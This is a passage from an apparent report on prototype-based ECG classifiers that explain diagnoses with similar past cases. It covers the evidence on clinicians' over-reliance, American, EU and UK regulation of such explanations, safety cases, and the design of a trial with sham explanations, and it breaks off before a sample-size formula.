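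The last round of the Czech experiment offers some indirect support for this idea. Doctors were more accurate when they chose among four suggested diagnoses than when they had no suggestion or a single wrong one. Novotny and colleagues think several options keep doctors from fixing on the first one and make them reason more deliberately. Doctors' confidence also followed their accuracy slightly better in this round.

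But one of the four suggestions was always right, so a doctor guessing at random would have been right a quarter of the time. With suggestions, the doctors only had to recognise the diagnosis instead of producing it themselves. They had also read the same ECGs twice before, though without learning the answers. A real program may omit the right diagnosis from its list, and the experiment didn't test what doctors would do then. Contrasting prototypes likewise help only if the program includes the patient's condition.

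A visible mismatch, such as a raised ST segment in the prototype but not in the patient's ECG, is another possible sign that the output is wrong, but poor matches also occur when the output is right. One sonographer in the fetal study complained that the highlighted region sometimes showed the back of the skull and sometimes the front, while the test image was in a different position. Crowd workers in the study by Davoodi and colleagues rejected more than half of all matches from prototype classifiers, although such classifiers are usually right.

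How useful a poor match is as a warning depends on how much more common it is among wrong outputs than right ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program is right about 80 of 100 ECGs, and that the match looks poor for 30% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones. That gives 24 right outputs and 12 wrong ones with poor matches. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, a clinician who rejected every output with a poor match would make 68 correct diagnoses, compared with 80 for one who accepted every output.

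This rule would improve on accepting every output only if poor matches were more than four times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. The rule is crude, and clinicians can instead treat a poor match as a reason to look at the ECG again, which takes time but doesn't necessarily lead them to discard a right diagnosis.

Spotting a relevant mismatch takes expertise. A nurse who doesn't know that QRS width matters may see two similar ECGs where a cardiologist sees an infarction and a bundle branch block. Less experienced readers may therefore be more likely to accept a misleading example, but they also have more to learn from a good one. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which explanations did not significantly help specialists in the task but could help other doctors.

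Comparing cases also takes time and effort. In the fetal study, participants spent an average of 17.2 seconds on an image with the prediction alone and 19.6 seconds with the explanation, which was not a significant difference. If the explanations added only two or three seconds, participants could hardly have compared the new image closely with four prototypes. Nicolson and colleagues cite evidence that over-reliance falls when a program's design forces people to examine explanations. An ECG program could, for instance, ask the clinician to record a diagnosis before it shows its own. This step would need to be very quick in an emergency department, where a few minutes can matter for a patient with a blocked artery.

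### The evidence on ECG prototypes

The two main studies of ECG prototypes did not measure any of these effects. Sethi and colleagues write that they did not evaluate ProtoECGNet's impact on clinical decisions, and propose a blinded user study to do so. Song and colleagues say their student study of ProtoSSL measured whether explanations were acceptable, not whether they were clinically useful. No one in either study diagnosed an ECG with and without the prototypes.

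EAGLE and the large trial of Queen of Hearts don't show how seeing similar cases affects clinicians' decisions, because they tested ECG programs without case-based explanations. In *Tell Me or Show Me*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) used eye tracking in an evaluation of diagnostic support for ECG reading. The same method could reveal whether clinicians who are shown a prototype compare it with the patient's trace or only read the label above it.

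Based on the EEG trial, non-experts would probably read ECGs more accurately with a good prototype model than without one. The fetal study suggests that much of that gain would come from the prediction, and that the explanations would affect individual clinicians differently. Neither result shows how often an ECG prototype would lead a clinician to accept a wrong diagnosis. The Czech trainees accepted 31% to 42% of wrong suggestions that came with no supporting case, so adding a prototype could raise or lower that rate considerably.

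The student study doesn't show which is more likely, because the students rated matches only for correct diagnoses. They found 83% of ProtoSSL's matches convincing. If they found only 40% convincing when the diagnosis was wrong, the matches could help clinicians catch errors. At 80%, a clinician who relied on the look of the match would accept nearly as large a share of wrong diagnoses as of right ones.

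## What regulators require of explanations

A company could probably sell a prototype-based ECG classifier without measuring how the examples it shows clinicians affect their mistakes. As of December 2026, American and European regulators expect evidence that ECG software is accurate and that users can understand its output. No rule explicitly requires makers to show that an explanation accurately reflects how the software produced its output, although they are not allowed to mislead users about what their products do.

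### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the FDA normally regulates software intended to diagnose disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision-support software in December 2016. The reasoning is that doctors who can check the basis for a recommendation can reject it, just as they can disagree with a textbook. The exemption might seem to reward companies for building programs with good explanations.

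The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions in the law. Exempt software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system that records signals from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
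3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

An ECG classifier fails the condition on signals, however good its explanations are. The FDA counts an ECG waveform as a pattern, and even a QRS complex. It treats any software that interprets the clinical meaning of a pattern as analysing it. Several of its examples involve the heart:

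| Software | Can it be exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatment options for a patient whose report contains a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation | Yes, if it meets the other conditions | It works from a written diagnosis |
| Detects atrial fibrillation in an ECG waveform | No | It analyses a pattern and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Uses the intervals between successive heartbeats to flag an irregular rhythm and recommend follow-up | No | The intervals form a pattern |
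| Uses written reports of ST elevation and blood test results to flag a possible heart attack | No | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |

In the example with the ECG waveform, the software that reads the recording is still a device, even though the FDA has already cleared the machine that made the recording. A maker would gain little by leaving out the diagnosis, because a program that only found similar past ECGs would still have to process the waveform to find them.

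Whether a program can be exempt depends more on its input than on the kind of explanation it gives. In another of the FDA's examples, a program uses a patient's age and average daily steps to list follow-up options for chronic lung disease. It shows the patient's figures beside those of similar patients from its database, and it can be exempt. A program that compared a patient's ECG waveform with those of similar patients could not be exempt.

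In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on clinical decision support software, but not for ECG classifiers. Staff explained the change at a public meeting in March, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The FDA previously treated a program as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. An example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays. The staff said this leniency does not extend to software that makes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveform data, such as ECGs.

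### What reviewing the basis involves

The condition on independent review can't exempt an ECG classifier, but it has led the FDA to describe in unusual detail what a clinician needs to check a recommendation. The FDA recommends that makers state who should use the software and for which patients, what inputs it needs, and how they developed and tested it. Makers should describe the data they used well enough for clinicians to judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. The output should also identify any of the patient's inputs that are missing or corrupted.

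The clinician should be able to see how the software applied its logic to the individual patient. The FDA gives comparison with a reference database as one way to show this, and a prototype display offers something close to that.

One of its examples suggests that showing a single match would not be enough. In the example, a program reads patients' records, including their latest mammogram reports, and lists follow-up options. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published summary results, but the program still fails the condition on independent review. The maker does not say clearly what information the program takes from the record. It also gives too few details about the data, including whether the test cases were independent of the training cases. Finally, the clinician cannot find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendations.

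ProtoECGNet's published explanations have a similar gap. They do not show how much the match added to the diagnosis or which features of the trace produced the score. Displaying all 1,037 scores would not solve the problem, because the FDA also tells makers to avoid information overload and put the information most relevant to the decision first. To do that, a maker would have to know which matches contributed most.

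A clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation may still rely on it too much. In the handwriting experiment, people who saw similar digits could review the program's evidence, but it made the program's mistakes look more reasonable to them. The FDA recognises the risk of over-reliance, which it calls automation bias. It distinguishes errors of commission, such as treating a healthy patient because the program reported an infarction, from errors of omission, such as overlooking an infarction because the program raised no alarm. Yet the FDA says only that makers may "in some cases" need usability testing to show that they meet the condition, and the law itself concerns what the software is intended to do.

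The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive task meets the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. That would exclude software that detects anterior infarction in an emergency department, although this diagnosis is among the best candidates for explanation by example.

### Getting an ECG classifier onto the American market

An ECG classifier is a device, so a company normally needs FDA authorisation to sell it. Most makers seek clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A maker with a new type of low- or moderate-risk product can instead ask the FDA to create a class for it. The FDA then writes special controls, which are requirements that later products of the same type must also meet.

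The FDA created one such class in 2018 for ECG software that consumers use without a prescription, such as an app on a watch. Its special controls require clinical tests of the software's accuracy and human factors testing, in which representative users try the product. These users must be able to interpret the output correctly, recognise when to seek medical care, and operate the software correctly after reading only its labelling, which is all the written information that comes with it, including instructions. The labelling must summarise the clinical tests and describe situations in which the software may not perform as expected.

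In 2023 the FDA created another class, for software that uses machine learning to suggest that a patient may have a heart condition and needs further tests. Makers must test the software's accuracy, assess the risk that users will misinterpret its output, and describe its limitations in the labelling. They do not have to explain individual results. Tempus, for example, obtained clearance for a yes-or-no tool that gives clinicians no such explanation.

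The FDA's more detailed advice, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for Implementation". It covers the whole life of a device that uses AI, from design to monitoring after release. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. An earlier FDA list had placed it in the second tier, along with planned final guidance on the human factors information that makers should submit.

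According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), explainability in the FDA's draft is largely a matter of describing the user's workflow and the interface accurately. The FDA encourages makers to submit screenshots or videos, and wants them to describe any pretrained model they used, including its training data. For ProtoSSL, this would mean describing the 8.1 million ECGs from which it learned its patterns, as well as the labelled ECGs that clinicians would see.

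According to King & Spalding's *FDA releases draft guidance on submission recommendations for AI-enabled device software functions*, the draft defines the user interface as "all points of interaction between the user and the device". That would include a display of similar ECGs, so a maker following the draft would have to describe it. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* notes that the draft's appendices cover designing for transparency, validating performance and evaluating usability, and include a sample model card, a short standard summary of a model.

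In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued joint, non-binding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. They ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. That qualifier allows for devices whose logic nobody can usefully describe. The regulators also advise makers to consider who needs the information and at what point in their work.

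### Changing the prototypes after release

A prototype is harder to replace than an ordinary illustration because it is also part of the model. Suppose a cardiologist notices that one of a product's infarction prototypes actually shows left bundle branch block. The maker could replace an ECG that only illustrated the help pages without affecting any diagnosis. In ProtoECGNet, however, the prototype's stored encoding contributes to patients' scores, so replacing it could change their diagnoses.

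In the United States, a maker generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but it can avoid a new submission by having the FDA approve a plan for the change in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). When the agency finalised an earlier version, Fox reported in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance* that makers could carry out the planned changes without new marketing submissions.

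A plan for a prototype model could let the maker remove mislabelled examples, choose replacements by a fixed procedure, and release the new version only if its accuracy stayed within agreed limits. The maker might also want to adapt the model to each hospital using that hospital's ECGs. Frozen ProtoSSL can be adapted to a new collection in seconds, but the legal and testing work would take much longer because each adaptation changes the prototypes, the weights and possibly the diagnoses.

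### Interpretation and oversight in the European Union

The European Union regulates ECG classifiers under its Medical Device Regulation, which has no separate requirement for AI software to explain individual outputs. Software that doctors use for diagnosis generally needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check devices. The maker must support its claims about safety, performance and clinical benefit with clinical evidence, and must reduce the risk of user error by taking account of users' training and working conditions.

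The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. As the law firm Osborne Clarke explains, AI in a regulated product is high-risk when the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. Most ECG classifiers should therefore count as high-risk. According to the European Parliament, recent amendments narrow the Act's definition of a safety component. This should make little difference to an ECG classifier, because the software is itself the medical device rather than a component of one.

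Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that deployers (the organisations that use them, such as hospitals) can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must give the system's accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, they must also include information that helps deployers interpret the output, and describe any capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining it. Because the instructions must describe this capability only "where applicable", a system does not necessarily need one.

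A bare similarity score from a prototype classifier, such as the 9.0872 in ProtoECGNet's infarction example, would at least be a problem under Article 13. The maker could add the usual range of scores to the instructions, but clinicians still would not know which features the model had matched.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but it contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful. One could reasonably argue that an unfaithful prototype display would breach the requirement of correct interpretation, because nobody can interpret an output correctly with the help of a false explanation. A maker could answer that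 "correctly" means knowing that a probability of 0.71 is not a certainty.

Technical standards could settle some of this by specifying what makers must measure. According to the European Parliament, the amendments postponed the high-risk duties partly so that the necessary standards would be ready first.

Under the AI Act, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment, so a maker will not need two separate approvals and can keep one set of technical documents. Like the American change plans, the Act lets a maker specify changes at the initial assessment and carry them out later without a new assessment, because they do not count as substantial modifications.

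### Whether patients have a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on AI. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices are normally high-risk under Annex I instead, so a patient who receives a wrong ECG diagnosis will usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

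Emergency departments may be an exception, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. If a hospital used an ECG program to decide who should see a doctor first, a patient it placed too far down the queue might be able to invoke Article 86.

Even then, the hospital would have to explain to the patient the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. It might say that the program rated the ECG as low-risk and that the nurse relied on this rating and the patient's normal blood pressure. That explanation could be clear and meaningful without describing how the program compared the ECG with its prototypes.

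Data protection law gives people further rights over decisions made solely by automated means. These rights are less likely to help when a doctor reads the ECG and makes the diagnosis, although a doctor who always accepts the program's output may not really be making the decision.

### Later dates and an unfinished reform

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act do not yet apply to ECG classifiers. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original date for applying these duties to AI in regulated products was August 2027. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

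In general, a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although the Act treats systems intended for public authorities separately. A company that launches an ECG classifier in early 2028 could therefore have to prove less about the classifier's interpretability than one that launches a similar product that autumn.

Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements might have stopped applying directly to medical devices under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which aims to simplify the device rules. The proposal would move devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I, where products must meet the high-risk requirements in full, to Section B, where most of them do not apply directly. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the Commission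 could then add specific AI requirements for devices through later legislation.

Members of the European Parliament also considered such a move as part of the AI Act amendments. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the high-risk label without any meaningful high-risk duties. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* supported the move. It gives the example of a company that makes pathology software for detecting cancer, which must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety under the device rules. It argues that a separate process for the AI component would duplicate this work without adding any meaningful check for patients.

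MedTech Europe's argument is stronger for accuracy than for explanations. The device rules already require evidence that a classifier works, so a second requirement for accuracy data may add little. But the rules do not mention automation bias or tools for interpreting AI output. Although they cover mistakes in use, a clinician who accepts a wrong diagnosis may have used the software exactly as the maker intended. Articles 13 and 14 address that situation more directly.

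The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that negotiators kept medical devices in Section A in their deal of 7 May 2026. The deal also included a power to limit duplicate requirements, but Taylor Wessing, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), expected that how the two laws fit together would be settled mainly through the reform of the device rules.

That reform is still under way. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and would then have to agree a final text with the member states' governments. A company planning an ECG product for 2028 cannot yet be sure that Articles 13 and 14 will apply to it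 directly.

### The United Kingdom and international guidance

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. An ECG classifier sold there is a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which require evidence of safety and performance but contain no general duty to explain an AI system's output. The MHRA's main statement on the subject is the set of transparency principles it issued with the FDA and Health Canada.

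The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which regulators from several countries coordinate their approaches, published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices in January 2025. It advises makers to give users clear, essential information and to assess how well people and the software perform together, instead of testing the model alone. By that standard, a study of clinicians' decisions would be better evidence than a survey of whether they like the examples. The principles have no legal force unless a national regulator adopts them.

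### "Explains its diagnosis by similar cases"

Suppose a company advertises that its ECG classifier "explains its diagnosis by similar cases". The phrase contains several claims, and the rules treat them differently:

| Part of the claim | What would have to be true | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| "Its diagnosis" | The classifier is accurate for the intended patients | Evidence of performance |
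| "Cases" | The ECGs come from real patients who had the stated diagnosis | Truthful labelling, but no specific test |
| "Similar" | The ECGs are alike in a way that matters to the reader | Output that users can understand, but no standard for similarity |
| "Explains" | The displayed cases account for much of the result | Truthful labelling, but no specific test |

The rules on misleading claims are the most direct legal support for faithfulness. The EU's Medical Device Regulation prohibits makers from claiming, in instructions or advertising, that a device has functions or properties it lacks. American law treats a device as misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any respect. Under either law, a regulator could object to a claim that the displayed cases "explain" a diagnosis if they had almost no effect on it. But the regulator would first have to discover the problem, and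 neither law requires makers to measure how much each case contributes.

A test of users' understanding would not be enough, as the textbook swap described earlier shows. In that example, a hospital replaces the displayed ECGs with better-looking ones and leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a company did the same and wrote in its instructions, "The program compared your patient's ECG with the one shown." In a human factors test, clinicians would accurately repeat this false statement, and the company would record that they understood the output. The swap would break the rules on misleading claims, but someone would have to examine the software to find out.

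Even an honest maker could overstate what its program's explanations show. If the model uses projection, the maker could truthfully say that the program "shows the past ECG that it scored as most similar". Checking the code is nearly enough to support that claim. Saying that the program "explains its diagnosis" suggests that the match is the main reason for the result, which neither ProtoECGNet's nor ProtoSSL's published tests establish. Regulators could reasonably ask the maker either to provide evidence for the broader claim or to use the narrower one.

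If the company added that the cases "help clinicians make better decisions", it would be claiming a clinical benefit and would need evidence about clinicians' decisions. Physicians' ratings of the prototypes would not support this claim, because the physicians did not use the prototypes to diagnose anyone. If the company sought authorisation only for the classifier's diagnoses, without claiming better decisions, it might not have to provide such evidence, even though clinicians would see the same display.

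### Whether regulators should require explanations

Opponents of a general requirement for explanations argue that thorough validation protects patients better. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it worked. A trial can similarly show whether an ECG program leads to earlier treatment or fewer missed heart attacks, even if nobody can describe how it reaches each result. One participant in the fetal ultrasound study took much the same view.

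Requiring example ECGs as explanations could also deprive patients of useful programs, such as those that detect a low ejection fraction, because past ECGs would explain little about their results. Where examples are possible, building them into the model may reduce its accuracy somewhat, as it did for ProtoECGNet. That loss might be worthwhile if the examples prevented mistakes, but a company would have to accept it even if they didn't.

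Validation is also better at finding some faults that people hope explanations will expose. In the muscle-filter example, a convincing match hid the fault from the clinician, but testing the classifier on ECGs from hospitals with different filter settings would reveal it in the error rates. Validation can also miss the fault if every test ECG comes from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but more varied test data would fix this.

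The best reason to want an explanation is that clinicians have to make decisions about individual patients, and validation only measures how a model performs across groups. In the screening example based on the 2019 heart-pump model, about one alarm in nine was correct. Validation can establish that rate precisely, but a clinician cannot use it to determine which alarms are correct. An explanation that exposed errors could help, and a further test, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart, could help more if one is available in time.

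Another reason to require explanations is that hospitals and courts generally expect doctors to answer for their diagnoses. A doctor who has seen only "yes" on a screen has little to go on when the program disagrees with their own reading, and little to tell the patient afterwards. Supporters of a requirement could fairly say that it is unreasonable to make doctors responsible for overseeing software they have no means to question.

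A rule that merely required an explanation might not produce explanations that work. A company could satisfy it with a heat map, although different heat-map methods can mark different parts of the same ECG. It could also choose the display that users found most convincing, which might lead them to accept more wrong diagnoses. Until regulators can say how companies should demonstrate that an explanation is faithful and beneficial, a general requirement would probably produce many explanations of uncertain value.

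A more limited rule would let makers sell a well-validated classifier without an explanation but require evidence for any explanation they chose to display. For a prototype model, the maker would have to show that the displayed cases contributed substantially to the result and that displaying them did not make clinicians more likely to accept wrong diagnoses. Existing rules on misleading claims provide a legal basis for the first requirement. The second would treat the display as a part of the device that can itself cause harm.

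This rule could discourage openness, because a company that gave clinicians reasons would have to pay for a study, while one that showed them only "yes" or "no" would not. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by matching the evidence they require to what the maker claims. A maker that described its display only as showing the most similar past ECG might need to check the software and test for harmful effects on a modest scale. One that promised better decisions would need a full comparison of clinicians with and without the display.

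## What evidence would justify using these explanations

To justify displaying similar cases, a company would need accuracy figures, software checks and a study of clinicians, and it would have to explain how these results together support its claim. Safety engineers organise such evidence in an assurance case, which *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes as a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The writer of the case keeps breaking the main claim into smaller ones until a test could support or refute each of them.

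A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use in a particular setting. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, writing one helps expose unstated assumptions. For a prototype display, one such assumption is that a doctor who finds a match convincing has learned something about the patient.

### Safety cases for medical AI

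*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for building safety cases for machine-learning components. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied this process to a program that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. They first defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, then counted these decisions in intensive care records.

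Clinicians had made one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. The program would have made one at 20,079. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty for such decisions, the number fell to 18,929, which was 12% below the clinicians' figure. Because the researchers had named the hazards first, they could count these decisions and then reduce them. But they tested the program's recommendations against old records, so the results don't show what doctors would do after seeing those recommendations.

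In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) criticise AMLAS for its coverage of the interaction between people and AI, which they rate as minimal. They analyse the clinician and the program as one system, with hazards that include over-reliance, distrust of the program, and unclear or inconsistent explanations. A safety case for a prototype display has to cover these hazards as well as the model's errors.

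Explanations can also serve as evidence in a safety case, for example by showing that a model uses a sensible feature. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) supports this use but argues that explanations are not sufficient alone. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explainability a routine part of England's safety standards for health software, in which its role is still limited and largely conceptual.

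### A case for an emergency department

Suppose a hospital wants to use a prototype-based classifier to help emergency doctors recognise anterior infarction in adults with chest pain. The hospital's main claim might be that doctors who see the classifier's diagnosis beside a matching past ECG make safer decisions than doctors who see the diagnosis alone. Six sub-claims would support it. The limits in this table are examples, and the hospital should set its own before it sees any results.

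| Sub-claim | Test | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The program is accurate on local patients | Run it on consecutive ECGs without showing doctors the output, then compare it with final diagnoses | It misses more infarctions than the hospital's agreed limit |
| The displayed cases carry the decision | Replace their scores with average scores and recompute the diagnosis | Fewer than half of the infarction diagnoses change |
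| The highlighted stretch is the one the model compared | Encode that stretch alone and recompute its score | The score usually changes substantially |
| The likeness survives a change of device or filter | Record the same patients on two machines, and apply different filters to stored ECGs | The best match changes more often than it does between two recordings on one machine |
| Doctors catch more of the program's errors with the display | Randomly assign doctors to read ECGs with or without it | They catch no more errors, or they reject many more right diagnoses |
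| The hospital notices drift, a gradual or sudden loss of performance | Feed altered ECGs into a copy of the system | Monitoring raises no alert within a month |

Evidence on local accuracy is limited, despite the number of datasets tested. Sethi and colleagues tested ProtoECGNet only on ECGs from the Berlin area. Song and colleagues tested ProtoSSL on six collections, but they fitted a new classifier to each one using that collection's labels. Their results show that a developer can adapt the method to a new hospital's data, but not that a finished product would work there unchanged. Each adaptation also changes the model, so the hospital would have to repeat the other tests.

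A local test needs enough patients with the disease. If the program detects 54 of 60 infarctions, its detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%. A hospital that requires at least 85% could not yet accept the sub-claim. The diagnoses used to check the program should come from evidence outside the ECG, such as an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries, because otherwise the test would miss any mistakes that doctors and the program both make.

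Neither ECG study reports whether the displayed cases account for most of the model's decision. A few matches might be enough to explain a decision even if one is not. In the fetal ultrasound study, four prototypes accounted for most of the pruned model's reasoning.

ProtoSSL's design ensures that the highlighted second is the one the model compared, but ProtoECGNet still needs the test. A result for one diagnosis may not hold for another. Goettling and colleagues note that in earlier comparisons of explanation methods, no method was best for every model or dataset. They conclude that developers must validate explanations again for each new classification problem. By the same reasoning, a successful test on anterior infarction would not cover premature contractions, or even anterior infarction after the model is retrained.

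No published test shows whether either ECG model's matches stay the same when the device or filter changes. ProtoECGNet's own preprocessing can alter the ST segment, because it filters out changes slower than about 0.5 cycles per second. Applied in one pass, a filter of this type lowers a constant elevation by about 27% within a tenth of a second, so an ST segment that began 2 millimetres high would fall to about 1.5 millimetres in that time. If the screen shows the ECG before this filtering, the doctor and the model compare different ST segments.

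The comparison with repeat recordings in the table matters because no two ECGs from the same patient are identical. Breathing and small shifts of the electrodes may change the best match from one infarction prototype to another. A new device or filter is a problem if it changes the match more than repeating the recording does.

### Matches for wrong and ambiguous diagnoses

Before running a full trial, researchers could ask doctors to rate the matches shown for wrong diagnoses, to find out whether a match's appearance gives any warning that the diagnosis is wrong. Song and colleagues left this for future work, along with ambiguous cases. A set of ECGs for anterior infarction could include some where later tests confirmed the program's diagnosis, some where they refuted it, and some on which cardiologists disagree. The doctors would see each ECG beside its match without knowing which group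 it came from.

For the ambiguous ECGs, researchers could ask doctors to estimate the probability of infarction before and after seeing the match. If the average estimate rose from 50% to 75% both for patients who turn out to have an infarction and for those who don't, the display would have made doctors more certain but no better at telling the two groups apart.

*CoProNN* (2024) describes a study that did include wrong outputs. Each participant identified wild bees in ten photographs with help from a program, which was wrong about two. The researchers chose wrong outputs whose explanations matched the wrong species, which made the errors hard to spot. One group saw only the predictions, and the other also saw the explanations.

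The researchers analysed responses from 75 people, including 150 readings of wrong outputs, but those readings covered only four photographs. The researchers also excluded five people who had identified fewer than four bees correctly, which may have removed some of those most misled by the explanations. A trial with doctors should keep such people in the analysis, since they may be the ones who would make dangerous mistakes.

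### Why the trial needs a sham explanation

A trial that compares an explanation with no explanation can't show whether the content of the explanation mattered, because people may respond simply to having been given a reason. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which someone asked to go first at a library's copying machine. For a small job, 60% of people agreed when the person gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

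Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with an app that recommended meals. They gave ten people no explanations, ten people real ones, and ten people empty ones, which might say only that the algorithm needed the user's details. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got empty explanations and ten who got real ones. When the app recommended a salad for someone who disliked salad, nobody without an explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were very small, but the choice of salad suggests that empty explanations can affect decisions as well as ratings.

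Explanations that people find equally satisfying can also differ in how much they improve performance. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave people chess puzzles with recommended moves. An empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while a useful one pointed out that the move attacked the king and rook at once. People found both kinds about equally satisfying, but those who received useful explanations played better.

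Empty or misleading explanations do not always increase reliance on an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI's predictions when bogus explanations accompanied them. The size and direction of the effect on reliance therefore have to be measured for each explanation display.

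Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* reports that people's expectations of AI can skew studies that have no placebo control, so results can change even without an explanation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends including a comparison group that sees no explanations and, when a study compares several kinds of explanation, another group that sees random ones. A planned ECG study in *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (2022) would compare no AI, a prediction alone, and a prediction with a heat map. The plan doesn't include a random heat map, so the study could not show whether the marked regions mattered.

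### A random ECG in place of the prototype

For a prototype display, a good sham is a training ECG chosen at random from those with the predicted diagnosis. The trial would have three groups of doctors, all shown the same diagnoses from the program. The first group would see only the diagnosis, the second would also see the true best match, and the third would see the diagnosis with the random ECG.

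The sham display has to look like the real one, with the same layout and a highlight of the same length around a heartbeat. Researchers should also match the two sets of ECGs for noise, or doctors might distrust the random ones because they are harder to read. Both displays could carry the caption "An ECG from an earlier patient with this diagnosis", which would be true in both arms. Neither display could show similarity scores.

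The following table shows how to interpret the results for diagnoses that the program got wrong.

| Doctors' accuracy on wrong outputs | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Equal with true and random ECGs, and better than with no ECG | Any example of the diagnosis helps, and the model's choice of match adds nothing |
| Equal with true and random ECGs, and the same as with no ECG | Examples do not help doctors catch errors |
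| Equal with true and random ECGs, and worse than with no ECG | Any labelled example makes wrong diagnoses more persuasive |
| Better with true matches than with random ECGs | The choice of match helps doctors notice errors |
| Worse with true matches than with random ECGs | Close resemblance makes wrong diagnoses more persuasive |

Equal results with both kinds of example would show that doctors gained nothing from the model's choice of case. If both kinds helped, the hospital could get the same benefit by putting a few labelled ECGs beside the output of any accurate classifier. The software tests address the separate question of whether the model ignored the displayed case.

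When the classifier is wrong, doctors could well make worse decisions if they see true matches than if they see random ones, since a close match can make a mistake look reasonable. If the classifier wrongly diagnoses an infarction, a random infarction ECG will usually look less like the patient's than the true match does, so the doctor may notice the difference and reject the diagnosis. But a random ECG may also look different when the patient does have an infarction, and the doctor may then reject a correct diagnosis. The trial therefore has to report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

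If true matches did better than random ECGs, this might be partly because projected prototypes are more typical examples. Researchers could check this by adding an arm that shows a random prototype for the same diagnosis.

### How many readings the trial needs

Suppose doctors who see only the diagnosis correctly read 60% of the ECGs that the program gets wrong. The hospital wants to be able to detect a fall to 50% with the display. The usual formula for the number of readings in each arm is:

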